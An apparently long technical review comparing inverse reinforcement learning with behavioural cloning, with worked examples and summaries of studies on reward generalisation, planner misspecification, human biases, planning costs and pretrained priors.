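*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested what rewards neural networks learn. In its first task, a point moves across a plane to a goal at the centre, and the learner gets four demonstrations of five steps each, one from each corner. A sensible reward would rise towards the centre from every direction. AIRL instead learned an X-shaped reward, high along the four demonstrated paths and low everywhere else.

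To test the rewards, the researchers used them to train new policies from starting points that the demonstrations hadn't covered. With AIRL's reward, the average squared distance from the goal at the end of a trip was 0.53, compared with 0.08 from the original starting points. Maximum entropy IRL with an exactly computed normaliser did little better, at 0.36, so poor approximation can't fully explain the larger distances. These averages are rough, since each comes from three training runs and the standard errors are larger than the averages.

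The paper's own method, BC-IRL, instead trains the reward to make the policy's actions match the expert's. After the policy takes a step towards higher reward, BC-IRL measures how far its actions are from the expert's and adjusts the reward to reduce that difference, by differentiating through the policy's update. A reward that is flat away from the demonstrations can't guide a policy exploring there, so this training pushes the reward to be informative more widely. BC-IRL learned a bowl-shaped reward centred on the goal, and its error from the new starting points was 0.04. All the methods used the same size of network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, so the improvement came from how training searched the class of possible rewards, not from a smaller class. This is direct evidence against the sceptic's fourth step.

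A second task used a simulated robot arm, 100 demonstrations, and goals inside a cube with 20 cm sides. The test cubes were larger, and the largest had about 21 times the volume of the original. The table gives the fraction of goals reached:

| Method | 25 cm cube | 40 cm cube | 55 cm cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy trained on BC-IRL's reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's reward | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
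| Behavioural cloning | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| GAIL's policy | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

Szot and colleagues emphasise the last column, where AIRL's reward did no better than a clone. The middle column is more favourable to ordinary reward inference, with 0.94 against 0.56. But the table compares new policies that could use a reward to practise in the larger cubes with a clone and a GAIL policy that had to act there without further training.

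More demonstrations hardly helped. In the largest cube, going from five demonstrations to 100 raised the share of goals reached with BC-IRL's reward from 69% to 76%, while the share with AIRL's fell from 42% to 38%. All the demonstrations came from the same small cube, so extra ones couldn't show what the reward should be outside it. The paper doesn't report how cloning does with five demonstrations, so we can't tell how many demonstrations learning a reward saves on the original task.

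The contrast between the methods also seems to depend on the task and the amount of policy training. With three times as much policy training on AIRL's reward for the moving point, the final error fell to 0.08. The peak of the X was in nearly the right place, but the policy took a long time to find it. In a version with an obstacle, BC-IRL's advantage over exact maximum entropy IRL almost disappeared (0.79 against 0.83).

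Later work has sought better ways to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, attribute the overfitting to accidental correlations in small, mixed sets of demonstrations. They add a regulariser based on causal invariance and report better policies when the dynamics change. *TW-CRL* (2025) gave its learners maze demonstrations with the goal in a single cell, then let the goal appear anywhere in the maze during training and testing. The average return of its method fell from 253 to 221, while GAIL's fell from 159 to 55. The comparison did not include behavioural cloning.

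Methods that pick one convenient reward often fail in new environments. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) therefore returns to the Bayesian approach and averages over all the rewards that fit the demonstrations, weighted by a prior that someone still has to choose.

### Is checking easier to learn than doing?

The best argument that rewards stay simpler than policies at scale comes from language models. Checking a completed Sudoku is much faster than solving one, a difference computer scientists call a generation-verification gap. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) propose in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model is a verifier and a policy is a generator, and that on many tasks the verifier takes less data to learn, even when both are networks of the same size.

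They tested this on summarisation, using human judgements of which of two summaries is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on these comparisons. Its reward is the log-probability of a whole summary relative to a reference model, which closely resembles the habit reward β log p. The alternative first trains a separate reward model on the same comparisons. The policy then writes 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on the best and the worst.

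Swamy and colleagues prove that fitting a reward model to preferences before training the policy gains nothing over training the policy directly, if both methods can represent the same rewards and the optimisation is exact. This result parallels the equivalence between behavioural cloning and reward inference with myopic rewards. In practice the two-stage method did clearly better, although the policy and the reward model started from the same network and used the same human data. They propose that the first stage finds a fairly simple reward, so the second only has to consider policies that are good for simple rewards. They also prove that, under idealised assumptions, the two-stage method amounts to maximum likelihood over that smaller set of policies.

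Several of the experiments support the explanation:

- Reward models much smaller than the policy ranked summaries about as well as reward models of the same size, and larger ones didn't help.
- For two-word summaries, where there is hardly anything to plan, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point of win rate.
- The advantage vanished when the score was the overlap with a reference summary (a metric called ROUGE-L). A verifier for this score has to store the reference, and a generator could simply copy it out.

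The difference in win rate stayed at 10 to 12 points as Swamy and colleagues reduced the amount of data. If the explanation is right, the difference should disappear with unlimited data, because enough examples would determine the policy completely. The researchers suggest that they had far too little summarisation data to see this. That may be right, but a constant difference doesn't show how many examples the reward model saves. They present the explanation as the one they failed to refute, which seems fair.

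Rewards read off a policy's log-probabilities are often less accurate than rewards from a separate output layer, but *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the burden of generating correct answers can't explain this. The paper compared the two kinds of reward using the same language model and data. One task was to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start. Such cycles are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. On new graphs, the log-probability reward picked the correct answer 99.3% of the time, against 98.0% for the separate layer, yet the policy behind it never produced a correct cycle. A policy can therefore learn to verify answers without learning to generate them.

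Razin and colleagues attribute this to the log-probability reward's dependence on exact wording. Raising the log-probability of one answer may not raise that of a paraphrase, and can even lower it. Similarly, in the corridor, a habit reward learned at cell 5 didn't carry over to cell 2. A separate output layer instead uses the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which paraphrases tend to share. When the test moved to mathematics or code, however, the log-probability rewards did as well as the separate layer or better. How a reward model computes its reward therefore affects how it generalises, even when the underlying network is the same.

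Theory gives a clearer idea of how large the saving could be. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) constructs a task in which only k of d features affect the true reward. From n comparisons, DPO's error is at least on the order of d/n, while a reward learner that looks for sparse solutions achieves about k log d / n. With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, the second figure is about 14 times smaller. The reward model can use all 1,000 features, so the saving comes entirely from the learner's preference for sparse solutions. But that learner has to search over subsets of features. The usual practical substitute is to penalise the absolute size of the weights. Its guarantee is √(k log d / n), which is better than d/n only up to about 14,500 comparisons in this example, ignoring constants.

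All this evidence concerns preferences. Demonstrations are a less convenient source of rewards because they don't include the rejected answer that a comparison does, so reward inference has to use a planner or trial runs to work out what the expert turned down. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a robotics paper, cites a theorem by Setlur and colleagues in which a verifier's error shrinks as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n for a policy that imitates varied experts. But that verifier learns from attempts scored as right or wrong, which a set of demonstrations doesn't include.

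*Verify to Amplify* (2026) describes a related problem in learning to check steps of reasoning. A learner that only sees transcripts of a perfect verifier may need many times more examples than one that interacts and gets corrected. The factor can be as large as the VC dimension of the class of verifiers, which is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. It therefore grows with the flexibility of the verifier, and large models are where one would most like to avoid needing the extra examples.

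### Tasks where the reward is not simpler

Swamy and colleagues use a maze as an example of a task that suits reward learning. A few successful routes can show that the goal is to reach the exit and that walking through walls isn't allowed, while a policy needs to know the right direction in every cell. Chess is similar, because the rules for winning fit on a page.

The opposite holds when the task ends after one step. Choosing which advert to show a visitor involves no planning if the choice doesn't affect later visits, and the best policy follows directly from the adverts' rewards. Piot and colleagues tested problems with a separate random reward for each action, which come close to this case, and cloning did better on them.

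Reward inference is also unlikely to need less data than cloning when the task is to match a particular person's way of doing something. A reward for writing in someone's handwriting has to describe that handwriting, just as a reward for overlap with a reference summary has to contain the reference. The same may be true of much of etiquette, which consists largely of conventions with no further goal to plan for.

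Some tasks have policies that are simpler than their rewards. A thermostat needs one rule, to heat when the room is below 20 °C. A reward that explains this rule might have to include terms for comfort, fuel costs and wear on the boiler, and a planner would also need a model of how the house loses heat. A few recorded switchings would be enough to clone the thermostat's behaviour if it only has to work in the same house.

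## What happens when the planner is approximate, learned or wrong about the demonstrator?

Reward inference needs fewer demonstrations than cloning because its planner turns a small set of candidate rewards into a small set of candidate policies. If the planner computes the wrong policy for the right reward, that set doesn't include the expert's behaviour, and some error remains however many demonstrations the learner gets. Reward inference with a faulty planner can still do better when demonstrations are scarce, but cloning may overtake it as they accumulate, because cloning doesn't use a planner and so avoids this error.

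### How soon cloning overtakes

A simple error model illustrates the trade-off. Suppose that after n demonstrations the learner's return falls short of the expert's by

- c_P / n for cloning
- b + c_R / n for reward inference

c_P and c_R are the logarithms of the numbers of policies and rewards, and b is the misspecification error from the planner. The two shortfalls are equal at n = (c_P − c_R) / b demonstrations. In the earlier problem with 4¹⁰⁰ policies and 100 goals, c_P is 138.6 and c_R is 4.6. With b = 0.05, cloning overtakes reward inference after about 2,680 demonstrations.

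These figures are only illustrative, because the class sizes come from upper bounds, real errors need not fall as 1/n, and a wrong planner won't simply add a constant to the error. But in this model, the saving depends on how good a policy one wants. To get within 0.1 of the expert's return, reward inference needs 92 demonstrations and cloning needs 1,386. To get within 0.06, they need about 460 and 2,310, so the saving shrinks from fifteenfold to fivefold. Only cloning can get within 0.05, and it needs about 2,770 demonstrations.

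The table shows the number of demonstrations at which cloning overtakes reward inference. In the last column, a better prior over policies reduces c_P to 30, which is equivalent to cloning searching only about 10¹³ policies.

| Planner's error b | c_P = 138.6 | c_P = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 670 | 130 |
| 0.05 | 2,680 | 510 |
| 0.01 | 13,400 | 2,540 |

Better planners lower b and postpone the crossing, while better policy priors lower c_P and bring it forward. Larger models could plausibly improve both, so it isn't obvious whether the crossing comes earlier or later as models grow.

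Cloning can also have an error floor, because the robot's policy class may not contain the expert's policy. For example, a robot gripper can't reproduce everything a human hand does. In that case, cloning overtakes reward inference only if cloning's floor is lower than b.

### A planner that searches too little

In the nine-cell corridor, two steps right at cells 5 and 6 led the exact planner to predict "right" at cell 2 with probability 0.90. A planner that searches only two steps ahead would assign left and right equal values if the goal were more than two cells away, so it would give each a probability of 0.5.

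The two steps are now less likely under goals 8 and 9, at 0.45 and 0.25 instead of 0.81. They are much more likely under goals 1 and 2, at 0.25 instead of 0.01, because those goals are too far from cells 5 and 6 for the planner to detect that they lie to the left. The prediction at cell 2 falls to 0.47, compared with 0.50 for the cloner with a separate prior for each cell. Reward inference has therefore lost its whole advantage, although the list of goals is as short as before.

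In this example, more data can correct the inferred reward but not the policy that the short search produces. If the true goal is cell 9 and the recordings cover the whole corridor, the learner eventually identifies the goal. But its planner still predicts a 0.5 probability of stepping right in cells 1 to 6, where the expert steps right nine times in ten and a cloner would learn to do the same. A better planner, given the inferred goal, would fix these predictions.

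A planner can also search perfectly through a wrong model of the environment. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the learner's return then differs from the expert's by at most

ε_π / (1 − γ) + γ (C + 1) R_max √(2ε_T) / (1 − γ)²

Here ε_π is the fitted policy's cloning loss, and ε_T is the KL divergence between the true and modelled next-state probabilities, averaged over the expert's states and actions. C bounds how much the learner's state-action visit frequencies can differ from the expert's, and R_max is the largest reward plus an allowance for the entropy bonus.

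The policy term grows in proportion to the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and the dynamics term in proportion to its square. With γ = 0.99 and ε_T of only 0.0001, the dynamics term is at least 280 R_max. No two returns can differ by more than 200 R_max, so the bound guarantees nothing. Actual losses may be far smaller, but the formula suggests that planning over long horizons, where reward inference should help most, also needs the most accurate model.

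### A wrong account of human error

People depart from the standard models in systematic ways that a more accurate planner doesn't correct. For example, psychologists often find that people discount hyperbolically, so that a reward r after a delay of d steps is worth something like r / (1 + d). Suppose a driver's route passes a café worth 10, with a restaurant worth 15 one step further. Three steps before the café, the driver prefers the restaurant by 3 to 2.5. At the café door, the driver prefers the café by 10 to 7.5 and stops there.

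Someone who discounts exponentially never changes their mind like this, because each step closer raises both values by the same factor. A learner that assumes exponential discounting has to treat one of the two choices as a mistake or infer a reward that explains both, such as an extra reward for stopping at a café door.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes earlier work that built hyperbolic discounting and attitudes to risk into reward inference. It also cites 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues (not the Chan who developed AVRIL), who found that a wrong model of the demonstrator can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them.

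Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even small modelling errors can prevent a learner from guaranteeing an accurate reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. If the learner's discount factor or model of the dynamics is even slightly wrong, it cannot guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards is below 0.5, at which they describe the rewards as nearly orthogonal.

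A made-up example shows how such a small mistake can matter. Suppose a reward function gives 99 for an action and −100 one step later. For a person with a discount factor of 0.99, the two amounts cancel, so they don't affect the person's behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.98, they add up to 99 − 98 = 1, which may be more than everything else the person cares about. The demonstrations can't show whether the person's reward includes such pairs, but the pairs can affect which actions are best once the discount factor changes.

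Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. A driver who only slightly prefers motorways to local roads chooses between them nearly at random, so the sampling error in any finite set of observed choices can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that the usual behavioural models offer no general protection against this.

A wrong temperature, by contrast, is harmless in their analysis. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, doubling the assumed α has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward, so the learner infers rewards half as large and still ranks all policies correctly. This works only if the reward class contains the rescaled rewards, so a learner restricted to nine goals with fixed values can't make the correction.

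These theorems concern recovering a person's preferences. The learner in the analysis always finds a reward that reproduces the observed policy exactly under its own wrong planner. The errors in the reward and the planner cancel out, so the learner imitates without error in the original environment. The wrong reward causes errors when someone plans for it with different dynamics or a corrected discount factor.

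Whether the errors cancel depends on how flexible the reward class is. A large class probably contains an odd reward that compensates for the planner's mistake, which lowers b for plain imitation but raises c_R. A small class keeps c_R low but may lack such a reward, leaving b high. A small class does help with recovering preferences, though. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, by excluding pairs of rewards that look alike under one discount factor and differ under another. The person's true reward would still have to be in the restricted class.

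A biased expert's demonstrations can be more informative than a rational expert's if the learner models the bias correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole, whose sizes the learner doesn't know. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the learner can't infer anything about their sizes. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can infer which one is larger.

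### Learning the planner from the same demonstrations

If nobody knows how the expert plans, one could try to learn the planner together with the reward. The trouble is that many combinations of a planner and a reward produce the same behaviour. For an expert who heads for cell 7, they include:

- a planner that seeks high rewards, with a high reward at cell 7
- a planner that seeks *low* rewards, with a low reward at cell 7
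- a planner that ignores the reward and always heads for cell 7, with a reward of zero everywhere

All three give the recorded actions the same probability, so no number of demonstrations can separate them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved impossibility results showing that a preference for simplicity is not enough to pick out the sensible combination. As Skalse and Abate summarise them, a learner that infers both parts from one stream of data, and prefers combinations that are simple overall, always has degenerate solutions available.

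Any combination of planner and reward has to contain enough information to generate the expert's policy. A planner that ignores the reward contains that policy and almost nothing else, so a combination that uses it can be about as simple as possible. A realistic account of a person's goals and biases has to specify more than the policy does.

If the aim is only to predict the expert in the same corridor, a degenerate combination does no harm, but reward inference may still lose its saving in demonstrations. Like a reward class that can explain any behaviour, a planner that can produce any policy raises c_R to at least c_P, unless the prior strongly favours particular planners.

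Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tested how well a learned planner works in practice. They represented the demonstrator's planning algorithm as a differentiable planner, which gradient descent can adjust until its output matches the demonstrations. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the reward in separate steps.

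Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could lead to a better reward than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planner with a differentiable one lost far more than accounting for the correct bias gained. In the crossover model, their method removed one source of b and added a larger one. They recommended combining flexible learning with what psychologists already know about human biases. Their experiments are from 2019, and a more accurate differentiable planner could change these results, though it wouldn't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

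### Inferring what the expert believes

One such middle ground is to model the expert as planning rationally from beliefs that may be false. Suppose a driver avoids the motorway because they mistakenly believe that roadworks have closed a lane. A learner that assumes the driver has the same accurate traffic data as it does will infer that the driver dislikes motorways. If it infers the false belief instead, it can predict that the driver will use the motorway after hearing that the lane is open.

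Wei and colleagues estimate the reward and the expert's believed dynamics T̂ at the same time. They maximise the average, over the recorded transitions, of

log π(a | s; R, T̂) + λ log T̂(s′ | s, a)

The left-hand term is the cloning log-likelihood of the policy that is soft-optimal for R under T̂. The other term comes from a prior that favours beliefs matching what actually happened, and λ sets how well we assume the expert knows the environment. The method is therefore again cloning with a regulariser, here applied to the expert's beliefs.

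The learner needs the prior because optimism and reward can explain the same action. A driver may turn left because the left road leads somewhere better, or because both roads lead to the same place and the driver overestimates how fast the left one is. With a small λ, the learner can explain any choice by assigning the expert beliefs that fit it.

A gridworld experiment showed the problem. The expert crossed a 5 × 5 grid to the upper right corner, and the learners received 100 trajectories of 50 steps. The reward was represented as the probability that each cell was the target, and the true value for the corner was 1. The learner's estimate for the corner was 0.21 with λ = 0.001, 0.43 with λ = 0.5 and 0.41 with λ = 10. A conventional two-stage method, which fitted the dynamics first and then held them fixed, estimated 0.36. At λ = 0.001, the inferred dynamics also allowed diagonal moves,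 which the grid forbids, and these tended to be towards the goal.

A large λ also guards against the errors in the dynamics discussed earlier, without a separate penalty for unfamiliar states. The believed dynamics have to be accurate where there is data. Elsewhere, training makes them as unfavourable to the learner's policy as possible, so the planner gains nothing by entering states where the model is wrong.

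Wei and colleagues tested two versions of their method on three simulated robots, with ten expert trajectories each. The learners also had one of three sets of recorded transitions of varying quality, which made nine settings in all. Their algorithms scored highest in six settings and came very close to the top score in two more. They did much better than cloning on Walker and HalfCheetah, but all the methods performed similarly in most cases on Hopper.

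The experiment provides little evidence about how many *demonstrations* the method saves, because the clone did not use the extra transitions and its scores came from an earlier paper. It also doesn't test the method on biased people. The experts were trained simulated robots, and Wei and colleagues leave biased demonstrators to future work. The version that estimates everything together was also unstable, alternating between nearly optimal and mediocre performance during training.

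### Shortening the planning horizon

A learner can also plan over a shorter horizon than the expert, deliberately using a discount factor γ below the expert's own γ₀. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this regularises reward inference, because fewer policies are optimal for some reward when the future counts for less. They bound the loss in value by

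2R_max / (1 − γ)² × √(log(|S| |Π_γ| / δ) / 2N) + (γ₀ − γ) R_max / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ))

where |S| is the number of states, N the number of recorded state-action pairs, δ the chance that the bound fails, and Π_γ the set of policies that the learner can reach with discount factor γ. Lowering γ shrinks the estimation error on the left and increases the cost of short-sightedness on the right. The bound is a guide to the direction of these effects rather than their size. With γ₀ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the right-hand term alone is 90 R_max, when the largest possible value is 100 R_max.

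Xu and colleagues prove that Π_γ grows with γ, from a single policy at γ = 0 to nearly all policies as γ approaches 1. The single-policy result seems to require that the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is fixed in advance. If the learner can choose the reward of every action freely, γ = 0 has the opposite effect, because the long-run value of an action is then just its own reward. The soft-optimal policy is proportional to exp(α R(s, a)), so fitting the rewards state by state is exactly behavioural cloning.

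With free action rewards, shortening the horizon moves the method from full reward inference towards cloning. In the corridor with a one-off reward at cell 7, γ = 0.9 made the preference for "right" 0.73 times as strong at cell 2 as at cell 5. That ratio falls to 0.125 for γ = 0.5 and to 0 for γ = 0. With a short horizon, a demonstrated step is informative only about nearby cells, and with γ = 0 each cell has to be learned separately.

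If the reward depends only on the state, setting the dial to zero gives all actions in a state the same value. The learner then acts at random, whatever the demonstrations contain, instead of cloning the demonstrator's behaviour.

Xu and colleagues tested two gridworlds of 100 and 225 cells with sparse goals, and two "objectworlds" where the reward depended on nearby objects. The true discount factor was 0.99. They sampled 20 smaller discount factors, used each to learn a reward from 80% of the data, and kept the one whose policy best matched the expert on the remaining 20%. They repeated this in ten environments per task with two standard reward-inference algorithms, one based on linear programming and the other on maximum entropy.

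The best horizon was shorter than the true one on all four tasks, and choosing it in this way gave fewer wrong actions than using a discount factor of 0.99. With the least data, a fairly long horizon worked best, because the learner had to extrapolate to so many unvisited states that the benefit of a longer horizon outweighed the overfitting it caused. The best horizon fell sharply with a moderate amount of data, then rose gradually as more data reduced the overfitting.

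With plenty of data, the linear-programming method made few errors even at very low discount factors, where it matched the expert one step at a time. Xu and colleagues say this supports an earlier observation that naive cloning can beat reward inference when demonstrations are abundant. The maximum entropy method could not match the expert this way because its reward was a linear function of a few features, which could not encode arbitrary actions.

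Using a deliberately wrong discount factor, as Xu and colleagues did, doesn't necessarily conflict with Skalse and Abate's results, because the two papers measure different things. Xu and colleagues counted the states in which the learner chose a different action from the expert, in the environment of the demonstrations. A reward that leads to few such disagreements may still badly misrepresent what the expert wants, and planning for it over the full horizon could produce very different behaviour.

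### What planning costs

Even a correct planner can need too many attempts to find a good policy. Most reward-inference methods improve the policy by reinforcement learning after each change to the reward, and reinforcement learning has to find rewarding behaviour before it can build on it. Suppose a task consists of 30 left-or-right choices, and only one of the roughly one billion possible sequences earns a reward. A learner that starts from the beginning each time may need about a billion attempts to find that sequence.

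Demonstrations can shorten the search. In a simulator, engineers can start the learner partway through an expert's trajectory, so that it practises the last few choices first and then works backwards. This technique, called expert resets, can exponentially reduce the number of trial runs if the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy.

*Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors* (Espinosa Dice, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) first proves that, without that assumption, no efficient reward-inference algorithm can learn a policy that competes with the expert in the worst case. Its 2025 successor, *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues), gives the details, adapting a theorem by Jia and colleagues. In some tasks with H two-way choices and up to 2^H candidate policies, any successful algorithm must make a number of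 queries proportional to the number of candidates, even if an expert will report the long-run value of any action on request. At H = 30, that is again about a billion queries.

The lower bound limits trial runs and computation, not demonstrations. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show this with the STILE algorithm, which is given the dynamics and picks the policy whose pattern of states and actions is closest to the expert's. Its estimation error grows only with the square root of log |Π| / N, where N is the number of recorded state-action pairs. The remaining error is proportional to the distance between the expert's pattern and the nearest one the learner can produce, which corresponds to b. But STILE compares every pair of policies, and 4¹⁰⁰ policies form more than 10¹¹⁹ pairs, too many to compare in practice.

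The negative result doesn't apply under *reward-agnostic policy completeness*. This condition concerns how much the learner can improve on its current policy at the states the expert visits. For a given reward, the learner's policies may achieve less improvement there than a free choice of actions would allow. The completeness error ε_Π is the largest such shortfall over all policies the learner might currently have and all rewards in the reward class. This error can be small even if the learner doesn't copy the expert's actions, as long as it has some other way to do about as well.

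With unlimited demonstrations, expert resets and rewards of up to 1 per step, the algorithm's shortfall is at most

H ε_Π + H² ε + H √(log |𝓡| / k)

where ε is the error of the inner reinforcement learning and k is the number of times the algorithm updates the reward. More computation shrinks the last two terms but not H ε_Π. With H = 100 and ε_Π = 0.02, the remaining loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100. The condition has a blind spot, however. On a cliff edge where no policy can recover from a single slip, it doesn't capture how hard the task is.

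Resetting the learner to the expert's states can also waste effort if the learner could never reach those states by itself. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a dunk when it starts near the hoop, even though it can't jump high enough to get there. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore also reset the learner to states from other recordings, ideally ones made by a similar robot.

They tested this by putting a barrier in a simulated maze, so that a four-legged robot could not follow the expert's route. Their algorithm, GUITAR, was the only interactive method that solved the maze. Resetting the robot to the expert's states failed, as did starting from the beginning each time. Cloning also did poorly, both in the maze and when the learner's limbs differed in length from the expert's. But the extra recordings in these main experiments came from the best policy available to the learner, which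 an engineer would not normally have before solving the task.

Recovering the reward itself is costly too. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how many samples it takes to estimate the set of all rewards compatible with an expert's behaviour, given a simulator that can start from any state. Their lower bound is proportional to

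H³ S A (log(1/δ) + S) / ε²

for S states, A actions and accuracy ε. Doubling the horizon multiplies it by eight, and doubling the number of states roughly quadruples it when S is large. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes up the same set of compatible rewards for experts who don't act optimally. An imitator needs only one reward that leads to good behaviour, so it can often get by with far fewer samples than this bound requires.

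## Can pretraining give behavioural cloning the same prior?

Reward inference needs fewer demonstrations when its prior favours purposeful policies, but pretraining might also supply such a prior. A network that has learned to predict the actions of many agents, each pursuing its own goal, may be able to infer a new agent's goal from a few steps. Fine-tuning that network on an expert's demonstrations is still behavioural cloning, with the prior now in the pretrained weights. This can work perfectly in theory, but small networks trained on narrow data have mostly failed to infer goals in new situations, and large language models do so inconsistently.

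### How a network can learn the Bayesian prediction

Suppose we have a prior over rewards and a planner, and want a network that predicts an expert's actions after a short demonstration. We can train it on simulated experts:

1. Draw a reward R from the prior and plan for it, which gives the policy π_R.
2. Let that policy act for a few steps to produce a demonstration D.
3. Pick another state s without regard to R, and draw the action a that π_R takes there.
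4. Train the network q to predict a from s and D, using the ordinary cloning loss −log q(a | s, D).

Each round starts with a new reward, which the network never sees. For a given s and D, the loss is smallest on average when the network's probabilities match how often the simulated experts took each action. Among the experts who produced D, the share with reward R is P(R | D), by Bayes' theorem. The best prediction is therefore

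q(a | s, D) = Σ P(R | D) π_R(a | s)

summed over rewards. Bayesian reward inference computes the same average over the posterior. The network produces it in a single pass, because all the planning went into making the training data.

Suppose we simulate 900,000 experts in the nine-cell corridor, 100,000 for each goal, and each acts once at cell 5 and once at cell 6. On average, 297,000 of them step right both times. If we then place those 297,000 at cell 2, about 266,100 step right, which is the same 90% that Bayes' theorem gave earlier.

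Counting works here because there are only four possible demonstrations with two steps. With twenty steps there are about a million, so most would appear rarely or never in the training data, and a network would have to generalise from similar ones. The exact result assumes unlimited training data and a network that can represent the answer.

If the network is pretrained on recordings of real people instead of simulations, it learns whatever prior their behaviour implies. One advantage over reward inference is that nobody has to model how people plan. If drivers in the data stop at cafés they had meant to pass, the network can learn to predict this without a theory of discounting, so it avoids the error that a wrong model of planning would cause.

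The prior may not have to be very good. In the problem with 4¹⁰⁰ policies and 100 goals, the elimination bound at ε = 0.1 was 1,386 demonstrations for plain cloning and 46 for reward inference. Suppose pretraining gives the 100 purposeful policies only 1% of the prior probability, shared equally. Each then has a probability of 1/10,000, whose negative logarithm is 9.2, and the bound is 92 demonstrations. This prior captures nearly all of the saving. (A 1% share did almost nothing in the corridor, but a table with nine entries leaves little to save.)

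All this applies to a network that takes the new demonstrations as *input*. Fine-tuning changes the weights θ instead. With a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights θ₀, it minimises

L(π_θ) + (λ/n) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

which has the same form as the negative log posterior, with a Gaussian prior centred on θ₀. But this prior depends on the distance between weights, and purposeful policies need not lie close to θ₀. After fine-tuning on two steps right, a network might predict that the expert will head right from anywhere, or it might change its predictions only at cells 5 and 6.

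### Learning a prior over rewards

Reward inference can learn from earlier tasks too. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) assumes that each task's reward comes from an unknown distribution, and puts a prior on that distribution. Demonstrations of earlier tasks show which rewards are common, and the updated distribution becomes the prior for the next task.

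Suppose 20 earlier experts in the corridor all headed for cell 9, and the reward learner began by counting one imaginary expert for each goal. It then gives the next expert a 21/29, or 72%, chance of heading for cell 9. If that expert steps right at cells 5 and 6, the predicted chance of "right" at cell 8 is 0.83, compared with 0.43 if all goals had started out equally likely. A cloner pretrained on the same 20 experts could in principle learn to make the same prediction. The reward learner's advantage is that its prior over goals still applies if someone changes the corridor's controls.

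Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the method on 20 related, randomly generated tasks, with demonstrations of 50 steps. It lost less reward than a version that assumed the same reward function for all the demonstrations, and the gap grew as demonstrations were added. Part of the gap arose because that assumption was false, which made the other version slowly worse as data accumulated. Comparing the method with a separate fit for each task would have better tested what the shared prior contributes.

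The same paper describes a second model, which updates a prior over policies on the demonstrated actions and then infers rewards using a prior on how close to optimal the expert is. A pretrained cloner could presumably supply the policy prior, so reward inference could use pretraining too.

Reward models for language already rely on pretraining. According to *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026), developers usually make them by fine-tuning a large language model, which gives them the understanding of meaning they need, and increasingly train them for general use. *GRAM* (2025) also trained its reward model on unlabelled data before fine-tuning it. On RewardBench, which tests how well reward models rank answers, the model's average accuracy was 11.0 points higher than that of an ordinary reward model that outputs a score, and 5.1 points higher than that of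 an ordinary generative one. These models learn from preferences, not demonstrations, but a fair comparison would still have to pretrain both the cloner and the reward model.

### Do neural predictors learn about goals?

Two benchmarks based on experiments with infants test whether a predictor has learned that agents pursue goals. The predictor is shown several short scenes of an agent's behaviour, then two possible continuations, only one of which fits the agent's apparent goal. It passes if it assigns higher surprise to the continuation that doesn't fit. Random guessing scores 50%.

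*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar et al., 2021) compared a neural network with inverse planning, which infers an agent's rewards and costs by simulating plans in a physics engine. The network, which extends ToMnet, compresses the earlier scenes into a vector and uses it to predict the agent's path. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic et al., 2021) tested two behavioural cloners and a network that predicts video frames. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Tan, Gothoskar et al., 2022) ran a Bayesian inverse planner on the same tasks.

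| Test | Inverse planning | Neural predictors |
|---|---|---|
| AGENT, all trial types seen in training | 96% | 90% |
| AGENT, one trial type held out | 94% | 65% |
| AGENT, one whole scenario held out | 94% | 71% |
| Baby Intuitions, agent prefers an object | 99.7% | 26–48% |
| Baby Intuitions, each agent has its own preference | 99.2% | 48–50% |
| Baby Intuitions, agent moves efficiently | 96.0% | 83–89% |

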